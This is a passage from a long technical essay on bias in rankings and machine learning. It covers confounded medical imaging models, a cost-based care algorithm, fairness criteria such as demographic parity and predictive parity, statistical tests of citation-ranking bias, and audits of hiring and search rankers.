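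The pneumonia model had probably learned to recognise the hospital. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of those with pneumonia but 20 percent of the rest, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second model, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9 percent of these X-rays. One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

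Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. They put together sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, in which 5 percent always had pneumonia but the cases were divided differently:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

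The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it seemed to do on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern was similar when the NIH had most of the cases.

A paper's age looks like the same kind of problem, since it also affects a score without being part of the target. But the hospital was correlated with pneumonia in the training data, whereas age is usually assumed to be unrelated to a paper's quality. Prestige is a closer match because it may be a fair clue to quality on average. A language model can therefore learn to rely on it and misjudge a paper when the credentials and the content don't match.

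Some misleading clues remain predictive across datasets. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on hospital X-rays may learn to detect the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model could perform well at other hospitals too and still be of little use, because it would miss untreated patients. Age bias in citation counts resembles this case more than that of the metal token, because testing on another set of citations would not expose it.

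Current models are far more capable than the ones from 2018, but they can also report a disease without the evidence for it. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They took 219 medical images that showed a lesion, such as a polyp, and had software paint over it with plausible tissue. They also made control images, in which the software painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. The models got the same question each time, for example whether the image showed a polyp. The measure was

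gap = share of erased images where the model denies the finding − share of control images where it denies the finding,

with "denies" covering both "absent" and a refusal to decide. The gap is 1 for a model that goes only by the lesion. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, and also for one that merely notices the editing.

The models were right on 83 to 89 percent of the images with a lesion, but they also reported the finding on 41 to 62 percent of the images where the lesion had been erased. Their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Their answers didn't depend on the question alone, because all nine output a request for a better image when given a plain grey one.

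Some of these reports may have been correct, because the software did not always remove the finding completely. Radiologists who examined 36 of the erased images still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the models reported it 43 percent of the time (95% interval 32 to 56), so imperfect editing can't be the whole explanation. These readings are interim because more radiologists are still reviewing the images. The models may have relied on surrounding tissue, an instrument in the image or a faint remnant of the finding, so a spurious correlation is likely but not proven.

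Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on images edited this way. It reported only 9.6 percent of the erased lesions and was still right on 84.9 percent of the images with a lesion. But on 103 pairs of unedited frames, each pair from one patient's colonoscopy, it did no better than the model they started from, so removing a bias from artificial examples evidently doesn't guarantee that it is gone from real ones. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from a hospital outside its training data.

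### A proxy as the wrong label

A *label* is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. If the label is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure, a model can predict it perfectly and still be biased. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) calls this measurement bias and traces it to how people choose, use and measure a feature. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives the example of an algorithm that estimated grades for students who couldn't sit their exams during the COVID-19 pandemic. It used past school performance as a proxy for ability, which was especially unfair to students whose past performance was low.

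The best-documented case of bias involves ranking as much as machine learning. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many health systems use commercial software to score patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one tool's scores, its inputs and the patients' later medical records from a large academic hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th.

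Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia.

To measure the effect on who was selected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected ranking. They repeatedly swapped healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

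The software did not use race, just as PageRank doesn't use dates. What it predicted was each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder even for insured people to get care, and the way doctors and Black patients deal with each other. The causes look like this:

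need → cost ← access to care

This is the diagram for citations again, with cost in the place of citations and access to care in the place of age.

The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients that each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

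| Label | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are reasonable, and none of the models does badly at predicting the others' labels. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Even 26.7 percent is far below the simulated 46.5 percent, partly because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict.

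Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled in the programme. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 percent.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then replaced the label with an index of predicted health and predicted cost, and changed nothing else. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

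*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the original findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The maker's replication largely addresses the concern about relying on one centre. It doesn't cover rival products, although Obermeyer and colleagues say that predicting cost was standard across the industry.

Changing the label worked because the medical records contained a measure much closer to need than cost is. Nobody has a comparable measure for scientific papers. The nearest is a list of milestone papers chosen by experts, which can have its own age bias.

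### Gaps in the data and feedback

Machine-learning researchers use the term *representation bias* when the training sample differs from the population. The standard example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with too few from outside Western countries. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that such a gap can also produce spurious correlations. The toy model that learned to prefer male applicants had this problem.

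Pages that a search engine never shows are also missing from its training data, but they are harder to recover. A team that lacks photographs from some part of the world can collect them, whereas a search engine can't collect clicks on a page until it shows the page to somebody. The missing pages are the ones that the old ranking scored low, so they aren't a random sample. PageRank doesn't have this problem in the same form because it scores every paper in the collection, though a paper that nobody has cited gets a low score, which may be just as unfair.

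Feedback can leave gaps in the data or change the data itself. If a bank uses a machine learning model trained on its past loans to refuse an applicant, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so the data for the next model contains no evidence of a wrong refusal. A popularity ranking also changes the records of the items it shows, because a song gets more downloads when it is placed at the top.

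Policing may be closer to the second kind. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which depends partly on how closely the police watch a group. If an algorithm sends more officers to a district, they will probably record more crime there, which raises the district's predicted risk again. In the care programme, feedback could have worked the other way, by making patients with high scores healthier. The researchers looked for this effect and ruled out a large one.

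In the simulations by Merkov and colleagues, the recommender recovered once the old log was no longer used. A citation count includes every citation a paper has received, so an early advantage stays in the total.

Some systems make two decisions, such as whether to show a recommendation and which item to show. Merkov and colleagues propose training a single model on both decisions and all the features behind them. Engineers can then simplify the system. This method can't be used for citations, because nobody has a record of why authors cited one paper and not another.

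### What sets rankings apart

In the pneumonia experiment, balancing the training data removed the difference between the hospitals, and in the care programme a new label removed most of the bias. Neither remedy is available for PageRank, which has no training step and therefore no labels. Changing its results requires changing the formula, the network or the finished scores. Rankings that learn from clicks do have labels, so the relevant distinction is between fixed formulas and trained models.

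A fixed formula is easier to understand than a trained model. A reader can work out on paper why PageRank favours the oldest of three equal papers. The pneumonia model had 6,963,081 parameters, and its behaviour could surprise the people who built it. Zech and colleagues found that a model could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without a mistake. They learned why only by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

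Positions in a ranking are zero-sum, as are the places allocated using some classifiers. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that care programmes have limited capacity, so each Black patient who gained a place in the simulation took it from a White patient. The change is easy to defend because the patients who gained places were sicker than those who lost them. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this only because they knew how ill the patients were.

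With rankings, the target is rarely known in this way. Developers normally test a model on *held-out data*, examples from the same source that they kept out of training. This test compares the model's predictions with the recorded label, so it can't detect a fault in the label itself. The cost-based model's predictions would have passed for both races, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model. Likewise, a model that perfectly predicted the citations of held-out papers would fully reproduce the age bias in citations.

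Held-out data can also share a confounder with the training data. Recognising the hospital raised the pneumonia model's score on X-rays from the same two hospital systems it was trained on, much as favouring old papers raised ranking algorithms' scores on the experts' list of milestone papers. Zech and colleagues could check their model against labelled X-rays from a third hospital system, but there is no comparable set of papers with reliable labels.

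Mariani and Lü say there is still no agreed way to evaluate measures of academic impact, and they call for a "gold standard" for doing so. A measure can also do well on one task and poorly on another. In the studies they review, PageRank identifies influential researchers well but does poorly at finding the people from whom information would spread furthest through a network.

### Criteria for fairness between groups

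Research on fairness in machine learning has produced several criteria for comparing groups, and proportional representation turns out to be one of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines *statistical parity*, also called *demographic parity*, as

P(S > s | group 1) = P(S > s | group 2),

where S is an item's score and s is the cut-off for selection. In other words, the same share of each group gets selected. Suppose that a group has n_g of the N items in a ranking and k_g of the top k places. Proportional representation requires

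k_g/k = n_g/N.

Multiplying both sides by k/n_g gives k_g/n_g = k/N, so the same share of each group's items is in the top k, which is demographic parity. US employment regulators use a looser version. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes it as the 80 percent rule, under which no group's acceptance rate may be below 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

Anyone can check demographic parity from the ranking and a list of who belongs to which group. The main alternatives also require knowing which items truly deserve to be selected:

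- *Equal error rates* means that deserving items are equally likely to be missed in every group, and undeserving ones equally likely to be selected.
- *Calibration* means that items with the same score are equally likely to be deserving, whatever their group.
- *Predictive parity* applies the same idea to a cut-off: among the selected items, the same share is deserving in every group.

Two fairness criteria, equal error rates and predictive parity, came into conflict over COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its error rates were unequal, because among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the software met predictive parity, because defendants rated high-risk were equally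 likely to reoffend whichever group they belonged to.

Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could not have met both. Let a share p of a group reoffend, and let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders that the software misses. It then correctly flags p(1 − FNR) of the group. If a share PPV of all flagged people reoffend, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the 1 − p who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

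FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, the false positive rate must be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If both error rates were equal, the software could not have predictive parity.

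Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that scores meant as probabilities can meet three fairness conditions together only if prediction is perfect or the property being predicted is equally common in both groups. The conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score of people with the property is the same in both groups, and that the average score of people without it is also the same in both groups.

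The reason takes only a few lines. Let p be the share of a group that has the property, y the average score of those who have it and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, or (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y).

Suppose a score estimates the probability that a person has some property. In each group, let p be the share of people who have the property, x the average score of those without it, and y the average score of those with it. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal p, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly equal values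 of p or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judgement as much as to algorithms.

The exception for equally common properties matters for rankings because corrections for age assume that great papers are equally common in every period. If they are, demographic parity, calibration and balance don't have to conflict. Meeting all three doesn't make a ranking useful, though, since giving every paper the same score would also meet them.

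Knowing the outcome doesn't show whether an algorithm is biased if the record of that outcome is itself biased. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an algorithm can be calibrated or have equal error rates and still preserve a bias in the outcomes, such as police being quicker to decide that members of minorities have broken their parole. The health software's scores were well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness, so whether they appeared biased depended on which outcome was measured.

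### Two fields and a hundred places

Suppose two scientific fields, X and Y, have 1,000 papers each, and a ranking should show the best 100. If 70 of these come from X and 30 from Y, a perfect ranking lists exactly those papers. If an administrator then requires 50 papers from each field, the ranking has to drop 20 of the best papers from X and add 20 from Y that aren't among the best 100.

The last column of the table shows a ranking that also lists 70 papers from X and 30 from Y but gets many of them wrong. Each cell gives X's figure first, then Y's.

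| | Perfect ranking | Forced 50 to 50 | Imperfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers listed | 70 and 30 | 50 and 50 | 70 and 30 |
| Deserving papers listed | 70 and 30 | 50 and 30 | 42 and 18 |
| Share of the field listed | 7% and 3% | 5% and 5% | 7% and 3% |
| Listed papers that are deserving | 100% and 100% | 100% and 60% | 60% and 60% |
| Deserving papers left out | 0% and 0% | 29% and 0% | 40% and 40% |
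| Undeserving papers listed | 0% and 0% | 0% and 2.1% | 3.0% and 1.2% |

The perfect ranking fails demographic parity. Because it lists 3 percent of the papers in one field and 7 percent in the other, it would also fall far short of the 80 percent rule. The forced ranking meets demographic parity but fails predictive parity and equal error rates. The imperfect ranking has predictive parity and misses the same share of deserving papers in both fields, so by Chouldechova's formula its false positive rates must differ. An undeserving paper in X is 2.4 times as likely to make the list as one in Y.

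All these figures depend on the true split being 70 to 30. Suppose instead that the best 100 papers come equally from both fields, and that X has 70 places only because its authors cite more papers in each article. If the order within each field is right, forcing a 50 to 50 split removes 20 undeserving papers and restores 20 deserving ones. The administrator's rule and the citation ranking are the same in both cases.

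A statistical test can show that a 70 to 30 split is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't distinguish these two cases. Information from outside the ranking, such as the average length of reference lists in each field, can make one more plausible than the other. Somebody still has to decide how the two fields compare in quality before calling either list unbiased.

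## Testing a ranking for bias

If 70 of the top 100 papers come from one field, the first question is whether chance could explain the split. The usual check compares the real ranking with a *null model*, a simulated ranking that is unbiased by construction.

### Counting the top 1 percent

The null model in *Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias in a large citation network* picks 1 percent of the papers at random, counts how many come from each field, and repeats this many times. The results show how far the counts in an unbiased ranking would differ from their averages by chance.

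Suppose a collection has 10,000 papers, 6,000 in field A and 4,000 in field B, and the top 100 of a ranking contains 75 papers from A. Blind draws of 100 papers contain 60 from A on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 9,900/9,999) ≈ 4.87.

The last fraction is there because the computer can't draw the same paper twice. The real count is 15 papers above the average, so its *z-score*, the gap measured in standard deviations, is 15/4.87 ≈ 3.08. Only 5 percent of blind draws fall more than about 1.96 standard deviations from the average, so chance is a poor explanation for the real count. Any count from 51 to 69 would have been within that limit.

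Most collections have more than two fields, and adding up the z-scores doesn't work because the fields compete for a fixed number of places. In the example, field B is 15 papers short and has a z-score of −3.08, but these are the same 15 places that A gained. The *Mahalanobis distance* d allows for this overlap. For this kind of draw it is

d² = Σ z_f² (1 − K_f/N),

where z_f is the z-score of field f, K_f is the number of papers in that field and N is the number in the whole collection. (The study's main text prints a small k, its symbol for a field's papers in the top 1 percent, but the derivation in its appendix uses the size of the whole field.) Field A contributes 9.47 × 0.4 = 3.79 and field B contributes 9.47 × 0.6 = 5.68. The total is 9.47, and its square root is 3.08 again.

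Apart from a factor of about 0.99, each field's contribution works out as

(actual count − expected count)² / expected count.

This is the standard chi-squared statistic, so a large field can contribute a lot to d² even if its share of the top places differs only slightly from the expected share.

### Six indicators, six failures

The study applied this test to 18.2 million papers in 19 fields. In one million blind draws, the average distance was 4.18, and 95 percent of the draws were below about 5.37. This bound is higher than the 1.96 for two fields because the distance includes chance differences across more fields.

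All six ways of ranking papers exceeded the bound:

| Indicator | Corrects for | Field with the largest share of d² |
|---|---|---|
| Citation count | nothing | Biology, 36% |
| Relative citation count | field and year | Computer Science, 24% |
| PageRank | nothing | Environmental Science, 36% |
| Age-rescaled PageRank | age | Physics, 34% |
| Age- and field-rescaled citation count | age and field | Economics, 32% |
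| Age- and field-rescaled PageRank | age and field | Mathematics, 25% |

*Relative citation count* divides a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. It was supposed to remove both biases, but on field bias it did only slightly better than PageRank, which ignores fields. The last two indicators, which compare each paper with the mean and standard deviation of its cohort, came closest by a wide margin. They still failed, probably because a cohort's number of top papers depends on the far end of its distribution, which can differ between cohorts with the same mean and standard deviation.

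Biology contributes more than twice as much as Environmental Science to the citation count's distance because it has 18.5 times as many papers, even though its relative deviation from its fair share is about a third as large.

The researchers then also split the papers by age into 40 equal groups, making 760 combinations of age and field. All six indicators failed again. Age-rescaled PageRank did better than relative citation count, even though it ignores fields. Rescaling for both age and field cut PageRank's distance to about a third of that of the best older indicators, but it now favored recent papers in almost every field, while the rescaled citation count ranked recent papers from some fields too low. The study's charts color a combination as biased if its count falls outside the 95 percent range. About 38 of the 760 combinations would fall outside it by chance even in a perfectly fair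 ranking, so a few colored cells are not evidence of bias.

The top 1 percent here contains about 181,930 papers, so many that a ranking can fail the test because of a bias no reader would notice. If a fair split between two fields, A and B, were 60 to 40, a ranking would fail whenever field A's share fell outside the range from 59.8 to 60.2 percent. Under the two indicators rescaled for age and field, every field has close to 1 percent of its papers in the top 1 percent, so the remaining bias between fields is probably harmless for most purposes.

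The result also depends on which fields the analyst includes. Mathematics and Medicine together account for 45 percent of d² for the rescaled PageRank, so a study that left them out could have found the ranking much fairer. For this reason, the researchers warn against choosing fields arbitrarily. The formula also assumes that each paper belongs to one group, while the average paper here belongs to 2.7 fields. A blind draw of real papers would select overlapping fields together, so the bound of 5.37 is approximate.

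### A simpler measure for age

When all the groups are the same size, as with 40 equal age groups, there is a simpler measure. Let n_g be the number of papers from group g in the top 1 percent and n₀ the number expected, which is a fortieth of the top 1 percent. Then

σ = √( (1/40) Σ (n_g − n₀)² )

is the typical gap between the actual and expected counts. Dividing it by σ₀, the gap that blind drawing would produce, gives a ratio of about 1 for an unbiased ranking. This is the same test in different units, since σ/σ₀ equals the Mahalanobis distance divided by √39. The 95 percent bound of the ratio is about 1.18.

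*Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality* applied this measure to 449,935 physics papers. PageRank had a ratio of 13.9. Its top 1 percent contained 4.6 times the expected number of papers from the oldest group and none from the newest. Citation count had a ratio of 7.0, and CiteRank, a version of PageRank whose random reader is more likely to start from recent papers, had 2.75. Rescaling for age lowered the ratio to 1.16 for PageRank and 1.10 for citation count, so both passed.

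The age-rescaled scores failed on larger collections. The table combines PageRank's ratios from Xu and colleagues with the typical gap σ, calculated as a percentage of the expected count.

| Collection | Items | σ/σ₀ | Typical gap | σ/σ₀ after rescaling | Typical gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics papers | 595,287 | 15.7 | 126% | 1.4 | 11% |
| High-energy physics papers | 829,708 | 22.1 | 151% | 1.9 | 13% |
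| US patents | 6,237,625 | 36.1 | 90% | 6.2 | 15% |

PageRank looks most biased on patents when measured by the ratio σ/σ₀, but is least biased there when measured by the typical percentage gap. The measures disagree because chance gaps shrink in relative terms as a collection grows, so the same bias produces a higher ratio in a larger collection. The ratio is useful for testing whether a bias is real, but the percentage gap is better for comparing collections.

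### Test sets that share the bias

A random ranking would pass the counting test but be useless, so researchers also check whether an algorithm places papers that experts admire near the top. The simplest score is the *identification rate*, the share of those papers that reach the top 1 percent of the ranking.

This score rewards a bias towards old papers if the experts' list is full of them. For this reason, sorting high-energy physics papers by age alone beat every real algorithm. LeaderRank, a close relative of PageRank, scored highest of these algorithms and also had the strongest bias towards old papers.

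Checking each milestone's rank at the same age doesn't solve the problem either. Sorting by age found none of them before they were 30 years old, but it beat every other method from about 40 years on. The average milestone on this list is 61 years old.

Xu and colleagues use a correction from *Identification of milestone papers* called the *normalized identification rate*. It gives a milestone less credit if the algorithm put too many papers of the same age at the top. If an age group has n_g papers in the top 1 percent and a fair number would be n₀, each of its milestones counts only n₀/n_g when n_g is larger than n₀. When n_g is smaller, its milestones count in full, with no bonus.

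The penalty can be severe. If papers are sorted by age, the top 1 percent consists of 8,297 papers, all from the oldest group, whose fair share would be 207. Each milestone therefore counts for one fortieth, and the score drops from 70 percent to less than 2 percent.

The corrected score reversed the order of the algorithms in high-energy physics, where LeaderRank fell from first to last of 16. It also made the results more consistent. Xu and colleagues scored each algorithm relative to the best one in each of the three collections and averaged the three scores. PageRank and LeaderRank, both rescaled for age, averaged 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.89 for the rescaled citation count, 0.69 for the plain citation count and 0.57 for plain PageRank.

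Some of this was bound to happen, because the penalty and the rescaled scores both assume that every period has the same number of great papers. Algorithms built on that assumption will tend to do better on a test that shares it, so the win of rescaled PageRank over plain PageRank is weak evidence that the assumption is right. The comparison between rescaled PageRank and the rescaled citation count is more informative, because both are nearly balanced by age and neither is penalized much. It suggests that who cites a paper carries information that the number of citations leaves out.

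### Changing the candidate

A counting test on job applicants works only if every group is equally qualified. A counterfactual test doesn't need this condition, because it keeps the qualifications fixed and changes only the applicant's identity.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for software that ranks job applicants. The researchers, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write CVs without personal details for 100 candidates in each of five jobs, then produce nine variants of each CV. Each variant added a different combination of sex, origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability. A ranking model scored each CV by how similar it was to the job description.

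The researchers applied nine measures to the nine variants and the neutral version, 90 checks in all. None failed, and four were borderline. Three of the borderline results concerned the general quality of the ranking, and one of those was for the neutral CVs, so it had nothing to do with bias.

Scores shifted by an average of 0.001 to 0.007, well within the limit of 0.02, but candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100. The largest of these average moves, the fourth borderline result, was for the variant describing an older French woman with a disability. In that variant, eight of the 50 candidates on the five top-ten lists lost their places. The study's main point is that checking only the scores would have missed these changes in rank.

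It is unclear how much of the movement comes from identity. A language model rewrote each CV to add the personal details, and the study has no control in which the model rewrote a CV without adding any. All nine variants moved candidates by similar amounts, as one would expect if the rewording mattered more than the details. The lack of such a control also weakens the experiments on prestige.

A bigger problem is that the study ranked each variant only against other CVs of the same variant. Suppose the software subtracted 0.015 from the score of every older woman with a disability. Their order among themselves would stay the same, so no measure based on rank would change, and the shift in score would be within the limit. The software would pass every bias check but still rank these women lower in a real list, where they compete with everyone else.

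This also undermines the study's check based on the 80 percent rule for selection rates. Ten out of 100 get selected in every variant, however the software scores the group, so the study instead compares how many of the original top ten keep their places. That is a useful measure of stability, but a stable list can still be discriminatory. A stronger test would put one altered CV at a time into a list of unaltered ones.

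Yashwant and colleagues present their results as a worked example from a single run, not as a finding about a product in use. They used a fixed rule to decide which candidates counted as suited to the job, without asking a recruiter.

### Ten audits that disagree

New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Buyers increasingly use audit scores to compare AI models, so the audit itself produces a ranking of the models. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tested in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* whether this ranking depends on which audit is used.

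One study ran ten audit tools on the same ten models, from American, Chinese and European developers, to look for gender bias about occupations. Some tools test whether the model answers with a stereotype when a question has no right answer. Others have it write a description of a person, work out whom a pronoun refers to, or choose between two equally good job candidates.

Eight of the ten tools detected bias, by the researchers' count. The other two use direct questions about stereotypes, which the models nearly always answered with "unknown" or "equal".

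The figure of eight is generous because Guey and colleagues took the absolute value of each model's average score on a tool, then checked whether the mean across models was above zero. That mean is above zero even if the scores are pure noise. On one of the eight tools, which asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, the models' scores were tiny and averaged 0.00 with their signs included. Five tools showed a bias that was both clearly above noise and consistent in direction.

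To measure agreement between the tools, the researchers used *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if the tools rank the models identically and close to 0 if their rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.07 on the nine models that every tool could score. Random rankings would average 0.12 and exceed 0.23 only 5 percent of the time. With so few models and tools, the test can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

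Mistral Large, for example, had the largest bias of the ten models when writing descriptions of people and when working out whom pronouns referred to, but none when choosing between job candidates. GPT-5.2 had the smallest bias in its descriptions but the third largest in its hiring choices. A buyer who relied on one of these tools could pick the model that another ranks last.

Two possible explanations are that the tools are too imprecise to separate such similar models and that they measure different things. Imprecision is certainly part of it. When the researchers split each tool's questions in half and compared the two resulting rankings, the corrected correlation was never above 0.57. Differences between models made up at most 12 percent of the variation in any tool's scores, and the rest came from differences between questions.

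They then added six older or smaller models so there would be larger differences to detect. Several tools became more self-consistent, and the one based on descriptions of people rose from 0.39 to 0.71. But their results still didn't agree with one another, even on the six weaker models alone (W = 0.11, p = 0.68). The two most reliable tools weren't included in this check, so some doubt remains, but the better explanation seems to be that the tools measure different things.

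Developers may have trained models to avoid discrimination in obvious hiring questions without changing what the models assume about people elsewhere. The direction of the bias supports this explanation. Models followed male stereotypes when they wrote freely or worked out who a pronoun referred to, but they usually favored the woman when they had to choose a candidate. In another run, they chose the candidate from a working-class background over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions.

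In a third run, on age, the tools did agree somewhat (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). But this result covered only seven models, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out tools that hardly distinguished between models.

Refusals also make bias hard to measure. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every hiring question about gender because it would have had to decide from names alone. That may be the right response, but it left the model without a score, so the researchers had to drop it from the comparison. They recommend reporting refusals separately, because counting them as unbiased would reward a model for not answering.

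Longer tests would reduce imprecision. The researchers estimate that the tool based on descriptions would need about 250 questions instead of 40 to reliably rank models this similar, and the least reliable of the three tools they made projections for would need about 1,000. More questions won't make two tools agree if they measure different things. The researchers tested their own reconstructions of all ten tools, including one they had originally designed, so the original versions might behave somewhat differently.

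### What users notice

Researchers who test a ranking for bias have to decide which groups to count and which attributes to change, and they may miss problems that bother the people who use it. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people in three workshops at the University of Glasgow to audit a search engine for Wikipedia.

The participants searched for "famous doctor" with two rankers. One matched keywords and did badly. The other, a neural model called MonoT5, scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of whether the relevant results are at the top. Participants liked its results but noticed that the doctors were mostly men and mostly European. The relevance score couldn't have shown this, because it depends only on whether each result fits the query.

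A counting test by gender could have found the same skew, but probably not from one search. If, say, 80 percent of Wikipedia's famous doctors were men, ten chosen at random would all be men about 11 percent of the time. An auditor would have to run many searches and decide whether a fair share of men would match their share in Wikipedia, the medical profession or the population.

The participants did much worse at noticing a manipulated result. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to a Wikipedia biography, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five for the search "Tylenol". Participants accepted the list at first and raised doubts about the biography only after the facilitators had repeatedly asked them to look more closely.

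Rezk and colleagues attribute this to trust, since MonoT5 had done well earlier in the session. The order of the workshop suggests a simpler reason. Before the main tasks, the facilitators had shown everyone a search for "chemist" whose results lacked diversity in gender and ethnicity, but no example of a manipulated page. Participants then noticed the lack of diversity and missed the manipulation. With 21 volunteers recruited on a university campus, the study can't show which explanation is right or how often ordinary users would notice either problem.

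### When two tests disagree

PageRank doesn't use a paper's date. If an auditor changed the date and left the citations alone, the paper's rank would stay the same, so PageRank would pass a counterfactual test for age. It fails the counting test badly because age affects its scores through the citations. The software that chose patients for extra care would likewise pass a counterfactual test for race, which it doesn't use. Software can also pass a counting test but fail a counterfactual one. If it marks women down for engineering jobs and up for nursing jobs, it could select equal numbers of men and women overall, but a counterfactual test on either kind of job would show the bias.

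| Test | What it requires | What a failure establishes | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting by group | The full ranking and each item's group | Chance doesn't explain the group's share | Biases that cancel out, and groups nobody counted |
| Experts' list, corrected for age | A list of great items and their dates | The algorithm misses items that experts value, or favours some periods | Any other bias that the experts share |
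| Counterfactual | Permission to rerun the ranking on altered items | The altered text changes the result | Bias that works through other attributes |
| Audit by users | People who know what they want from the ranking | Somebody has a specific complaint to investigate | Problems that nobody thought to look for |

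## Correcting scores and reordering results

Developers can sometimes correct a bias in a ranking without replacing the algorithm behind it. They can compute PageRank or citation counts as before and then adjust the scores, or they can keep the scores and reorder the list. Corrections to paper rankings mostly adjust scores, while most methods for ranking people fairly reorder the list.

### Dividing by the average

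The relative citation count, a paper's citations divided by the average for its field and year, comes from *Universality of citation distributions* (2008) by Filippo Radicchi, Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano. A paper with 40 citations scores 4 if the average is 10, and so does a paper with 8 citations if the average is 2.

The three physicists found that the fields' shares of the top 20 percent varied by 12.37 percentage points under plain citation counts and by 1.15 points under relative counts. Chance alone would produce a variation of about 1.09 points, so relative counts looked unbiased.

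However, *Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias in a large citation network* found in the later test on 18 million papers that the relative count also gave too many top places to both the oldest and the newest papers.

Dividing a paper's citation count by its cohort's average fails when citations are spread more unevenly in some cohorts than in others. Suppose two papers from different cohorts have 40 citations each, and both cohorts average 10. In the first cohort the standard deviation is 5, so most papers have between 5 and 15 citations and 40 is extraordinary. In the second it is 30, because a few papers have a hundred or more and most have hardly any, so 40 is good but not rare. Both papers have a relative count of 4, so a ranking by relative count will take far more of its top papers from cohorts like the second.

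### Counting in standard deviations

The *rescaled score* allows for this by also dividing by the spread:

R = (s − μ)/σ,

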